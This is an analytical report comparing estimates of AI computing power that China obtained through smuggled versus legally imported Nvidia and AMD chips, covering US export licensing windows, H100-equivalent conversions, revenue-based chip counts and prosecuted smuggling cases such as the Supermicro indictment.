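# Smuggled and legally imported AI chips in China: how much computing power each supplies, and why their timing differs

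## AI chips, US export rules and the unit of comparison

Chinese companies have legally bought the American-designed AI chips that US rules allowed at the time, and have also bought better models smuggled in against those rules. In April 2026, the analyst Aqib Zakaria estimated how much computing power came from each source in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. His central estimate was that the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 equalled that of 452,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and that legal imports equalled about 460,000. Zakaria called the conclusion that smuggling supplied about as much as legal trade strange.

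Zakaria's estimate of the legal total is much more precise than his estimate of smuggling. He puts the legal total between 395,000 and 570,000 with 90% confidence, while his range for smuggling runs from 193,500 to 1,345,000. Within weeks, the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI hardware, published a second estimate of smuggling in *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. On that median, smuggling supplied much more computing power than legal imports.

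### The chips and the servers around them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do the huge number of parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. By late 2025, the Californian company Nvidia accounted for roughly half of all AI chips sold and over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. AMD is its smaller American rival. Google and Amazon also design AI chips, but these mostly stay inside particular companies' data centres, and ChinaTalk assumes that none has reached China. Almost all of these firms send their designs to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes nearly all of the world's AI chips and joins each processor to fast memory from Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron.

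Buyers mostly run the chips in servers, which commonly hold eight each, or in racks of 72 for the newest models. Nvidia sells some complete servers itself, and companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble or sell the rest. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that the servers Nvidia sells itself made up about 20% of its data-centre revenue.

This division of labour makes the chips harder to count. An indictment may give the value of a batch of servers but not the number or model of the chips inside. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that this customer can be a server assembler rather than the company that will use the chips. Because a chip later smuggled into China can appear in Nvidia's accounts as an ordinary sale to a buyer elsewhere, company accounts are nearly useless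 for counting smuggled chips, though they are a good basis for counting legal imports.

### How a US export licence works

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, explains that BIS's authority extends to chips made with American inputs and technology. A chip made in Taiwan and shipped from Southeast Asia can therefore still fall under US rules.

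The rules set technical limits using measures such as "total processing performance", which is roughly the number of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it handles. A seller can export a chip within the limits to an ordinary Chinese customer without a licence. For a chip above them, the seller must apply for a licence, which the Commerce Department can grant, refuse or leave pending. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the H100 and its successor, the H200, exceed the threshold almost tenfold.

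Nvidia responded to the limits by designing weaker chips for China that complied with them. In April 2025 the US government imposed a licence requirement on one of these chips, the H20, and late that year it gave Nvidia a licence to sell the much stronger H200. The performance ceiling, meaning the most powerful chip that China may lawfully buy, therefore depends on individual licensing decisions as well as published thresholds. The count of legally imported chips depends heavily on the dates of these changes, so it covers each change separately.

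### Which laws smuggling breaks

Sending a chip above the ceiling to China without a licence breaks US law, even if the chip passes through several other countries first. Diversion is the step at which a chip leaves its lawful supply chain for a forbidden destination. On 19 March 2026 the US Department of Justice unsealed an indictment accusing three people connected to Supermicro, including a co-founder, of conspiring to smuggle AI chips to Chinese customers. The firm itself is not named in the charges, according to FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026).

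Malaysia, a common stop on the way to China, has required a permit since 14 July 2025 to export high-performance AI chips of US origin or move them through the country, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025). The government used a catch-all clause in its Strategic Trade Act, which requires a company to notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead if it knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone could misuse the goods, even if they are not on the official control list. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* links the measure to concern that traders were using Malaysia as a hub for getting around US controls. In June 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport stopped 72 servers that the paperwork described as computer parts. The chips inside were worth about $13 million,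 according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026).

Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud in March 2025, in cases that reportedly concern the transfer of Nvidia chips to China. Fortune (2025) reported that the servers had travelled from the United States to Singapore and then to Malaysia, and that Singapore's government did not know where they had ended up. Anyone counting smuggled chips has to decide how to treat cases like this, in which the chips were fairly clearly diverted but may not have reached China.

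Selling export-controlled chips inside China is not illegal, as Epoch AI notes and TechHQ's *Silicon secrets* reported in 2024. Chinese authorities have, however, acted against chips that US rules allowed. In September 2025, China's cyberspace regulator told companies including Alibaba to cancel their orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip that Nvidia had designed to avoid the US restrictions, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). China also restricted imports of the H20 after the US reopened that trade in July 2025.

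Dealers in China who break no local law can advertise, quote prices and talk to reporters. This makes the trade easier to estimate, because researchers can observe the resale market as well as prosecutions abroad.

### The H100-equivalent

Counting chips alone would mislead, because the best chip in this trade performs about seventeen times as many operations per second as the weakest. Both estimates therefore convert every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), with Nvidia's H100 as the yardstick. Epoch AI defines the unit as follows:

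H100e = number of chips × (peak dense 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ the same figure for an H100)

"8-bit" means that each number takes up 8 bits. AI models can use fairly imprecise numbers, and a chip works faster when each number takes up fewer bits. "Dense" means that the chip carries out every calculation; manufacturers can advertise a higher speed when the chip skips zeros. For a chip that cannot work in 8 bits, Epoch uses the 16-bit speed. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* explains that the speeds come from manufacturers' datasheets. They are therefore the chips' theoretical maximum speeds, and nobody has measured them in a Chinese data centre.

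Each factor below is a chip model's total H100e divided by the number of chips. The figures come from Epoch AI's table of chip sales, except those for the MI308X, which come from ChinaTalk.

| Chip | Description | H100e per chip | Chips that make 1,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia's leading chip from 2020 | 0.315 | about 3,170 |
| A800 | A100 with slower links, for China | 0.315 | about 3,170 |
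| H800 | H100 with slower links, for China | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| H20 | Heavily reduced relative of the H100, for China | 0.150 | about 6,690 |
| H200 | H100 with more and faster memory | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| B200 | Nvidia's next generation, from late 2024 | 2.53 | about 396 |
| MI308X | AMD's reduced MI300X, for China | 0.66 | about 1,510 |

The H20, the largest item among legal imports, shows how the conversion works. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second and an H20 about 296 trillion, so each H20 counts as 0.1496 H100 equivalents (H100e). ChinaTalk puts Chinese purchases at 1,495,352 H20s, or about 224,000 H100e. Roughly 88,500 smuggled B200s would supply the same rated computing power, which is about one B200 for every seventeen H20s sold legally.

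Two of the factors are less certain than they appear in the table. For the B200, You et al. use the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems, which run about 10% faster per chip than a standalone B200. A B200 in an ordinary eight-chip server should have a factor of about 2.3. If smugglers mostly moved servers of that kind, the usual factor slightly overstates the computing power they supplied.

The MI308X figure of 0.66 H100e looks too high. AMD designed the chip to satisfy the same US limits as the H20, yet this figure would give it more than four times the H20's arithmetic speed. The figure may come from the full MI300X, since it is almost exactly half the 1.32 that Epoch's table implies for that chip. If the MI308X rated about the same as the H20, the 32,500 units in ChinaTalk's count would supply about 4,900 H100e instead of 21,523, and the legal total would fall by less than 4%. You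 et al. are unsure whether AMD ever shipped the chip in high volume.

### What peak operations leave out

H100e does not account for memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can read from its own memory. Bandwidth matters because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and it matters most for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. The H100 and the H200, for example, both count as exactly 1.0 H100e, although the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80 and does better at inference.

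The omission affects the comparison itself because of the H20. The US limits and H100e are both based on arithmetic speed, so Nvidia reduced what H100e measures when it designed the H20 to meet the limits, but it left the chip with outsized memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk says the H20 is arguably more powerful than an H100 for serving inference, even though its H100e rating is only 15% of the H100's. Since H20s make up almost half of ChinaTalk's legal total, H100e probably understates how useful legal imports are to a company that mainly runs models. The comparison of the two totals should therefore include a recount by memory bandwidth.

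By contrast, ignoring the speed of links between chips overstates the legal total. Training a large model spreads the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links leave chips idle. Nvidia made the A800 and H800 by slowing these links, but each keeps the full rating of the chip it came from. The two chips supply about a third of the legal total. The overstatement is probably modest, because ChinaTalk describes both as barely downgraded.

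Epoch's Inference Performance Index of November 2026 is a broader measure that includes memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year by this index, against 2.6 times for 8-bit computing power. Newer hardware seems to gain more from such a measure than older hardware. That would favor the smuggled chips, which include the B200s, though the H20's memory favors the legal imports.

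Nearly all the chips, both smuggled and legally imported, are Nvidia's and run the same software, so software matters less in this comparison than it would in one with Huawei's chips. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) argues that a mature software ecosystem is one reason Chinese buyers want American chips.

Difficulty with repairs affects only the smuggled chips. Nvidia would not service a cluster of them, and ChinaTalk leaves open how well other engineers could repair one. Some of the 452,000 may therefore deliver less computing power than their rating, though nobody has a figure for the shortfall.

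### What the count includes

Both smuggling estimates count chips that had physically entered China by the end of 2025, so they should exclude diverted chips that stopped elsewhere, such as in a Malaysian warehouse. The legal figures are based on sales to Chinese companies, regardless of where the chips are located. Epoch AI thinks most chips owned by Chinese companies are probably in China, so the mismatch should be small. ChinaTalk excludes pending H200 orders from the legal total.

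Both the legal and smuggled totals include any chips that have since failed or been retired. You et al. estimate a typical lifespan of three to six years, so some of the A100s bought between 2020 and 2022 may already be gone, whereas most smuggled chips arrived in 2024 and 2025. Including them favours the legal side, but even if every legally bought A100 had failed, the legal total would still be about 400,000 H100e.

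The comparison excludes Chinese-made chips, although Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of computing power in China, at least by rated speed. ChinaTalk estimates that these chips supply about 904,000 H100e. The comparison also excludes capacity that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centres, which US rules generally permit. ChinaTalk's estimate for this capacity, about 1,026,000 H100e, is much less certain. Legal and smuggled imports together make up roughly a third of the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk believes Chinese companies can use.

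## Counting legal purchases, window by window

The count of legal imports starts with company accounts. Nvidia and AMD report revenue every quarter, and their managers tell investors a fair amount about which products it came from. Converting that revenue into a number of chips is harder, because it depends on knowing which chips Chinese customers could legally buy at each date.

Those dates mark a series of legal windows, periods when a company could lawfully sell a particular chip to buyers in China. Until mid-2025, US rules alone determined when the windows opened and closed. After that, the Chinese government also limited how many chips came in.

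| Dates | US rules | Chinese government | Best chip on legal sale | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 to October 2022 | Allow the A100 | – | A100 | 0.315 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | Limit arithmetic speed and link speed | – | H800 | 1.00 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | Limit arithmetic speed much more tightly | – | H20, from February 2024 | 0.15 |
| April to July 2025 | Require a licence for the H20 | – | None of these | – |
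| July 2025 to January 2026 | Allow the H20 again | Restricts H20 imports | H20, in tiny numbers | 0.15 |
| January to November 2026 | License the H200 case by case | Admits small batches from the summer | H200 | 1.00 |
| From 17 November 2026 | Leave H200 licensing in place | Withholds large-scale approval | Nvidia no longer ships the H200 | – |

The rated arithmetic speed of the fastest chip China could legally buy tripled after the first US controls, because the H800 belonged to a newer generation than the A100. It then fell by 85% with the H20 and returned to its earlier level with the H200. The table leaves out AMD's MI308X because its rating is doubtful.

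### From revenue to chips

ChinaTalk takes its legal figures from Epoch AI's sales data. To build that dataset, You and colleagues start from the revenue that Nvidia reports for its data-centre business. They keep the part that Nvidia calls "compute", which leaves out most networking equipment, and subtract a further 1–5% for software and cloud services. Using managers' remarks to investors, they split each quarter's remainder among chip models. The last step is a division:

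chips sold = compute revenue × the model's share of it ÷ average price per chip

Every input is uncertain, so they run the calculation many times with random values from plausible ranges and report the median and a 90% interval. Nvidia's fiscal year runs about eleven months ahead of the calendar, so the "third quarter of fiscal 2027", for example, ended on 25 October 2026.

Prices are a weak point because You and colleagues have to rely on press reports and analyst estimates, which do not always specify whether a price is for a bare chip or a chip inside a server. An eight-chip H100 server costs about 38% more than the eight chips alone, according to one cost breakdown, so dividing server revenue by a bare-chip price overcounts the chips. You and colleagues widen their price ranges to allow for this.

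One good test of the method is to compare its estimates with Nvidia's own shipment figures. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million chips of the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so it is about 8% too high on the older chips and 15% too low on the newer ones. Because Huang's figures left out China, the comparison suggests how far off this kind of estimate tends to be but cannot confirm the Chinese numbers.

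### The A100, 2020 to October 2022

Nvidia first shipped the A100 in June 2020 and could sell it in China until BIS issued its first controls on such chips in October 2022. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers took 197,789 A100s in that time, or 62,363 H100e. They also bought about 3,000 of AMD's equivalent, the MI250X, which added 582 H100e.

A100 purchases are the least certain part of the legal count. Nvidia sold the same A100 worldwide, so the model name doesn't show where a chip went, and analysts have to estimate China's share of sales. The chips that followed were made for China, so analysts can treat almost any sale of one as a Chinese purchase.

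Nvidia's revenue by region is an unreliable measure of China's share, because the region may only be where the customer receives the bill. Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary reported $104 billion of revenue in 2025, before the company stopped breaking out the figure, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). An invoice sent to Singapore can cover servers bound for Malaysia, the United States or China. Counting all of that revenue as Chinese would give a far too high total, while counting only bills sent to China would miss whatever Chinese companies bought through offices elsewhere. Critics cited in the same article trace as much as 20% of Nvidia's revenue to "China-linked demand", but that presumably includes data centres abroad that serve Chinese customers, so it doesn't measure how many chips were sold to China.

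The A100 figure may also start too late. ChinaTalk describes it as covering about two years, yet You and colleagues begin their series in 2022. At $12,000 a chip, a price within the range You and colleagues give, 197,789 A100s would have cost about $2.4 billion, or 21% of Nvidia's $11.3 billion compute revenue in the fiscal year that began in early 2022. China accounted for 19% of data-centre sales in the next window, so purchases in 2022 could explain nearly the whole count. If ChinaTalk added nothing for 2020 and 2021, the true legal total is higher.

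### The A800 and H800, October 2022 to October 2023

The October 2022 controls set limits on both arithmetic performance and the speed of links between chips. The A800 and H800 complied because their links were slower. BIS closed this window in October 2023 with a revised rule that covered both chips. Chinese customers bought 121,077 A800s and 116,423 H800s in the year between the two rules, according to ChinaTalk. The A800s supplied 38,175 H100e of computing power and the H800s supplied 116,423 H100e, about three times as much from slightly fewer chips.

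Regional revenue is more useful for the A800 and H800 than it was for the A100. The two chips were Nvidia's flagship products for China, so their share of its sales should roughly match China's share, which You and colleagues put at about 20%. For prices, they use a *Financial Times* report of around $10,000 for an A800 and a Reuters report of 2 million yuan, or about $280,000, for a server with eight H800s. A comparable H100 server cost about $270,000, so they give the H800 the same price range as the H100, $25,000 to $35,000. They exclude H800 street prices of up to $69,000, reported in another article, as unrepresentative. The midpoints of their ranges put China's spending on the two chips at about $5 billion.

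### The H20 and the MI308X, 2024 to April 2025

The revised rule limited arithmetic speed far more tightly, so Nvidia needed a new design. It first shipped that design, the H20, in February 2024, about four months after it lost the right to sell the H800. The window lasted until April 2025, when the US government imposed a licence requirement on the H20.

The H20 is the best-documented chip in the legal count, and a reader can nearly reproduce its total from You and colleagues' inputs. Nvidia's compute revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year from February 2024 to January 2025, and the H20 made up about 13% of that, or $13.3 billion. At an average price of $12,200, that is 1.09 million chips. H20 sales in the following quarter were $4.6 billion, or another 404,000 chips at $11,400 each. The total is 1.49 million, compared with ChinaTalk's 1,495,352. Analysts cited by Reuters had separately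 estimated about 1 million H20s and over $12 billion of revenue for 2024, reasonably close to the fiscal-year figures.

China spent about $18 billion on H20s and got roughly 224,000 H100e. That is about $80,000 per H100e, compared with about $30,000 for the H800. Buyers were paying partly for the H20's memory bandwidth, which H100e doesn't measure. Even so, the tighter rule made arithmetic speed much more expensive to buy legally.

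AMD's equivalent, the MI308X, was on sale in the same period. ChinaTalk counts 32,500 of them, or 21,523 H100e at the rating it uses. Like the rating, the chip count is uncertain, because AMD usually reports revenue from its AI chips together with revenue from its ordinary server processors. For most quarters, You et al. estimate the AI share, anchored to AMD's statement that these chips earned over $5 billion in 2024, and then divide by a price to get the number of chips.

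AMD took an $800 million charge because of the April 2025 controls and estimated that they would reduce its annual revenue by $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion. If the MI308X cost about as much as the unrestricted MI300X, at $10,000 to $15,000, that revenue would represent 100,000 to 180,000 chips a year. The count excludes these chips because AMD never sold them, but the fact that it expected to sell so many makes 32,500 earlier sales easier to believe.

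### Adding the windows

The purchases in each window add up as follows.

| Chip | Chips bought | H100e | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 197,789 | 62,363 | 13% |
| MI250X | 3,000 | 582 | under 1% |
| A800 | 121,077 | 38,175 | 8% |
| H800 | 116,423 | 116,423 | 25% |
| H20 | 1,495,352 | 223,658 | 48% |
| MI308X | 32,500 | 21,523 | 5% |
| Total | 1,966,141 | 462,724 | 100% |

China legally bought nearly 2 million chips, with the combined rated computing power of about 463,000 H100s. Three-quarters of the chips were H20s. The H800s, all bought in a window that lasted about a year, made up only 6% of the chips but a quarter of the computing power.

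ChinaTalk gives a 90% interval of 395,000 to 570,000 H100e and attributes its width mainly to the A100. Uncertainty about the A100 explains the top of the range better than the bottom. The total would reach 570,000 if China had bought about 340,000 more A100s, which is conceivable if two years of sales are missing. But the lower end is about 68,000 H100e below the central total, and removing every A100 would subtract only 62,000 H100e.

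The price of the H20 matters nearly as much. With the same revenue, an average price of $15,000 would lower the total by about 45,000 H100e, and an average of $10,000 would raise it by about as much. These prices are at the ends of the 2024 range that You and colleagues use. ChinaTalk's interval also allows for an MI308X order that Alibaba had placed but not yet received.

The 463,000 can be roughly checked against Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese companies legally held just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time. Adding ChinaTalk's figure for Huawei's chips, about 701,000 H100e, gives 1.16 million, or 5.8% of a world total of about 20 million. The two shares should be close because both come largely from the same sales data, so an error in that data would affect both.

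### The H20 after July 2025

In July 2025 Washington allowed H20 sales again, which could have opened a large window for legal purchases. The H20 had earned Nvidia $4.6 billion in the last quarter before the licence requirement, and the company already had stock it could not otherwise sell.

China then restricted imports of the chip, and the expected orders did not come. According to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's call with investors, H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025 because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. That is roughly 1% of the earlier quarterly figure. At $11,400 each, $50 million would buy about 4,400 chips, or 660 H100e. Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $57 billion, according to its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, in *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

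A count based only on US rules would treat the second half of 2025 as an open window and might include sales at the old rate for those months. That would add more than 100,000 H100e that China never bought.

Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for the H20 in the quarter to April 2025 and reversed $180 million of it in the next quarter. Both amounts appear in a footnote to the results that Nvidia (2026) published in August 2026. The charge is almost the same size as H20 revenue in the quarter to April 2025, but it records a loss, so an analyst should not add it to sales.

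### The H200 licensing scheme

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% payment to the government, according to the legal-news site JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the legal text in January, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had presumed that it would deny a licence for such chips, but from 15 January 2026 it would consider each application on its merits. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued in the bureau's announcement that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen American technology.

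The new policy covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An H200 has a total processing performance of about 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so the limit corresponds to about 1.33 H100e. The policy doesn't cover the B200, which has a total processing performance of more than 36,000. A chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, which stops Nvidia from designing a new one to fit just under the limit, as it did with the H20.

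For each product, the total processing performance that a company exports to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what it has shipped to US customers for use in the United States, counted from the product's launch to the date of the application. Because this cap compares shipments of the same chip, it effectively limits the number of chips. If US customers had received 1 million H200s, China and Macau could get up to 500,000 in total.

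The applicant must certify that exports will not delay any American customer's order or take manufacturing capacity away from chips for the United States. It must also rule out military users, describe the buyer's physical security, and list any customers in China and six other countries who will use the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test, in the United States, a sample from every shipment.

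That last condition matters because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. The chips must enter the United States before going to China, and they incur a 25% tariff on entry. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the licensing rule. The law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) says that only exports from the United States qualify. BIS still presumes it will refuse an application to send the same H200 to China from Singapore or Malaysia. The same chip can therefore be legal or smuggled depending on its route, so from 2026 the model name no longer shows which count a chip belongs in.

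The H200 and the A100 are both sold worldwide, but H200 sales to China are easier to identify because every legal sale needs a licence, and Nvidia has told investors how much it earned from licensed sales.

### H200 sales in 2026

The US government had agreed to the sales by mid-January, but Nvidia shipped no H200s under the new scheme until its quarter ending on 26 July. China was the main obstacle. On the day BIS released the rule, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reported that White House adviser David Sacks was describing China as "rejecting" the chip.

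By May, Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Chinese officials later relented a little. In July the technology publication *The Information* reported that they were prepared to let companies buy limited quantities for training models, possibly fewer than 200,000 chips in all, but wanted them to give priority to Chinese processors for inference. Both reports appear in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by late August, according to *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

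*Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported that the first shipments made up less than 1% of the quarter's $89 billion in data-centre revenue, or less than $890 million. The 20,000 chips for ByteDance and Tencent would have cost about $500 million at the 2025 price, so the two reports are compatible.

Sales then rose sharply. On 17 November Kress, who had become interim chief executive the week before, told investors that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. Hopper is the generation that includes the H100 and H200. She also said on the call that the company was "no longer shipping" them there. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), also a Reuters story, adds that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The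 day before the call, the US government had barred advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. Technopolis News presents the halt as a retreat under pressure from Washington, which is plausible but goes beyond what Kress said.

Legal purchases depend heavily on Chinese consent. According to 凤凰网, the United States allowed each approved company to buy up to 100,000 H200s, or as many as a million for ten companies, subject to the 50% cap. Beijing was reportedly willing to admit fewer than 200,000, and Nvidia sold even fewer. This report counts a window as open only when both governments allow the trade, and the stricter of the two sets the limit. The seller can also close it, as Nvidia did in November.

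### How many H200s $2.4 billion buys

Nvidia gave the revenue but not the number of chips, so the estimate again needs a price. You and colleagues put the average price of an H100 or H200 in 2025 between $22,000 and $30,000, with a central value of $25,600:

$2.4 billion ÷ $25,600 ≈ 94,000 H200s ≈ 94,000 H100e

The low and high ends of the price range give 109,000 and 80,000 chips. The tariff could lower the count further. If Nvidia charged Chinese customers an extra 25% to cover it, and included that in its revenue, the price would be $32,000 and the count 75,000. The calculation also assumes that the whole $2.4 billion came from H200s, although Kress used the wider term "Hopper data centre products", which could include servers or other models. A figure between 75,000 and 110,000 seems reasonable.

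Resale prices in China would be the wrong ones to use here. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October, dealers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Nvidia receives none of that increase when someone else resells its chips.

Even at the low figure, China legally bought more computing power in one quarter than in the whole A100 window, on ChinaTalk's count. At the central price, it bought about 40% as much as it got from all its H20s. The first shipments, in the quarter to July, add at most 35,000 chips at the same price, so licensed H200 sales in 2026 come to between 94,000 and 129,000 H100e. The total of 463,000 excludes these sales because it stops at the end of 2025.

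Some of these chips may not have reached mainland China. AsiaOne cites two people who said about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November, waiting for Chinese approval. One person said several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, while others said small quantities were arriving through intermediaries.

The stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's figures. At $25,600 each, 600,000 H200s would be worth about $15 billion, but licensed sales to China over the two quarters were below $3.3 billion. Unless the two people overstated the number, Nvidia must not have reported most of the chips in Hong Kong as licensed Chinese sales. Nvidia could still own many of them. At its gross margin of 75%, making 600,000 H200s would have cost it roughly $3.8 billion, and it held $31.6 billion of inventory in July. Distributors could also have bought some in sales that Nvidia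 reported under another heading. An estimate of China's computing power should exclude these chips until they cross the border.

### Other legal sales in 2026

Nvidia's quarterly reports show no other large sales of AI chips to China in 2026. The first H200s shipped in the quarter to July. The $2.4 billion in licensed sales made up 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter to October.

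Nvidia's forecasts are a poor guide to its sales in China. In August it told investors that its outlook for the next quarter assumed no data-centre computing revenue from the country, but it then made the $2.4 billion in sales there. The November outlook makes the same assumption (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*), but Nvidia has also said that shipments have stopped, so unexpected sales are less likely this time.

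The RTX Pro 5500 graphics card could add considerably to the legal count. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of them by October, with a combined list price above $35 billion, according to AsiaOne. The card is less powerful than the H200 and complies with the US limits. Kress's announcement covered only licensed Hopper products, so it did not include this card. If, for illustration, each card had the computing power of an H20, 3 million would supply about 450,000 H100e, almost as much as all legal purchases up to the end of 2025. But China has already told companies to cancel orders for a similar card, the RTX Pro 6000D, so these cards should be counted only when Nvidia delivers them and China lets them in.

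## Counting smuggled chips from prosecutions and investigations

Smugglers do not report their sales, so a count of smuggled chips has to start with the cases that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered. Epoch AI listed the alleged diversions of 2024 and 2025, reduced them to allow for doubt, and then scaled up the sum to allow for smuggling that nobody had noticed:

smuggled H100e = sum over all cases of (H100e alleged × share that reached China) × reporting accuracy ÷ detection rate

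Reporting accuracy is a general adjustment for false or exaggerated allegations. The detection rate is the share of all smuggled computing power that has become public. If prosecutors and reporters have found a quarter of it, the true total is four times what they found.

All of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch uses Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation many times with random inputs, as You and colleagues do for legal sales. The median result is about 530,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch's headline figure of 660,000 combines this with a second estimate based on chip dealers in China. CNAS (2025) had also extrapolated from known cases and estimated a median of around 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone.

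### The list of cases

Epoch lists twelve cases. The table groups five together because they are small and involve sellers or buyers whom reporters found in China.

| Case | Chips | H100e | Assumed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 | Half B200 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 | 80% B200 |
| Aperia | about 10,000 | about 10,000 | H100 |
| Li Ming | about 5,600 | about 5,600 | H100 |
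| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | H100 |
| ALX Solutions | about 1,600 | about 1,600 | H100 |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | 126 | A100 |
| Five sellers and buyers in China | about 9,300 | about 9,200 | Mixed |
| Total, as published | about 157,000 | about 282,000 | |

The rows add up to within about 1% of the published totals. Supermicro and Megaspeed together make up 252,000 H100e, or 89% of the list, and no other case exceeds 4%. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how many chips reached China in these two cases.

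Some of the smallest entries have the firmest evidence. Epoch takes its figure of 1,776 H100s in the Hao Global case from a plea deal, which indicates that the chips reached China. Hao Global appears to be the Houston company that, along with its owner, pleaded guilty to smuggling, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The authorities also seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash during that investigation, and the count should exclude any chips they seized before export.

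The Janford Realtor entry seems to match a Florida case. Prosecutors there charged four people with conspiring to export Nvidia chips, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Aperia and Li Ming appear to be the Singapore fraud cases, whose servers may not have reached China. Aperia and Li Ming make up about half of the list outside Supermicro and Megaspeed, so even the total without those two companies is not very reliable.

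Epoch leaves out attempts that are known to have failed. In the spring of 2026, for example, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send servers to China through Thailand. The group tried to order 750 servers for about $170 million, 600 of them with restricted chips, but the purchases appeared to have failed by February 2024, according to The Daily Signal. Nvidia said in CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* that the group received no chips from the company. At eight chips a server, counting this case would have added 4,800 chips that apparently never shipped.

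Fines can't be used to count smuggled chips. Fortune (2026) reported that the Bureau of Industry and Security had announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over twelve months for illegal transfers of semiconductor technology to China. Most of that came from two cases that did not involve smuggled AI chips. Applied Materials paid $252 million over chipmaking equipment, and Cadence agreed to pay $95 million over chip-design technology.

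### Supermicro: what prosecutors allege and what they have proved

In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, the Supermicro co-founder, Ruei-Tsang Chang, who worked in the firm's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, an unnamed company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors allege that the defendants arranged for it to pass servers on to customers in China.

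The $2.5 billion is the value of what Company-1 bought, and prosecutors do not allege that all of it reached China. They give a specific figure for only about a fifth of it, at least $510 million worth of servers that they say went there between late April and mid-May 2025. Otherwise they say only that "most" went there, in a passage of the indictment that Epoch quotes. Epoch therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth reached China, with a midpoint of three quarters of the purchases.

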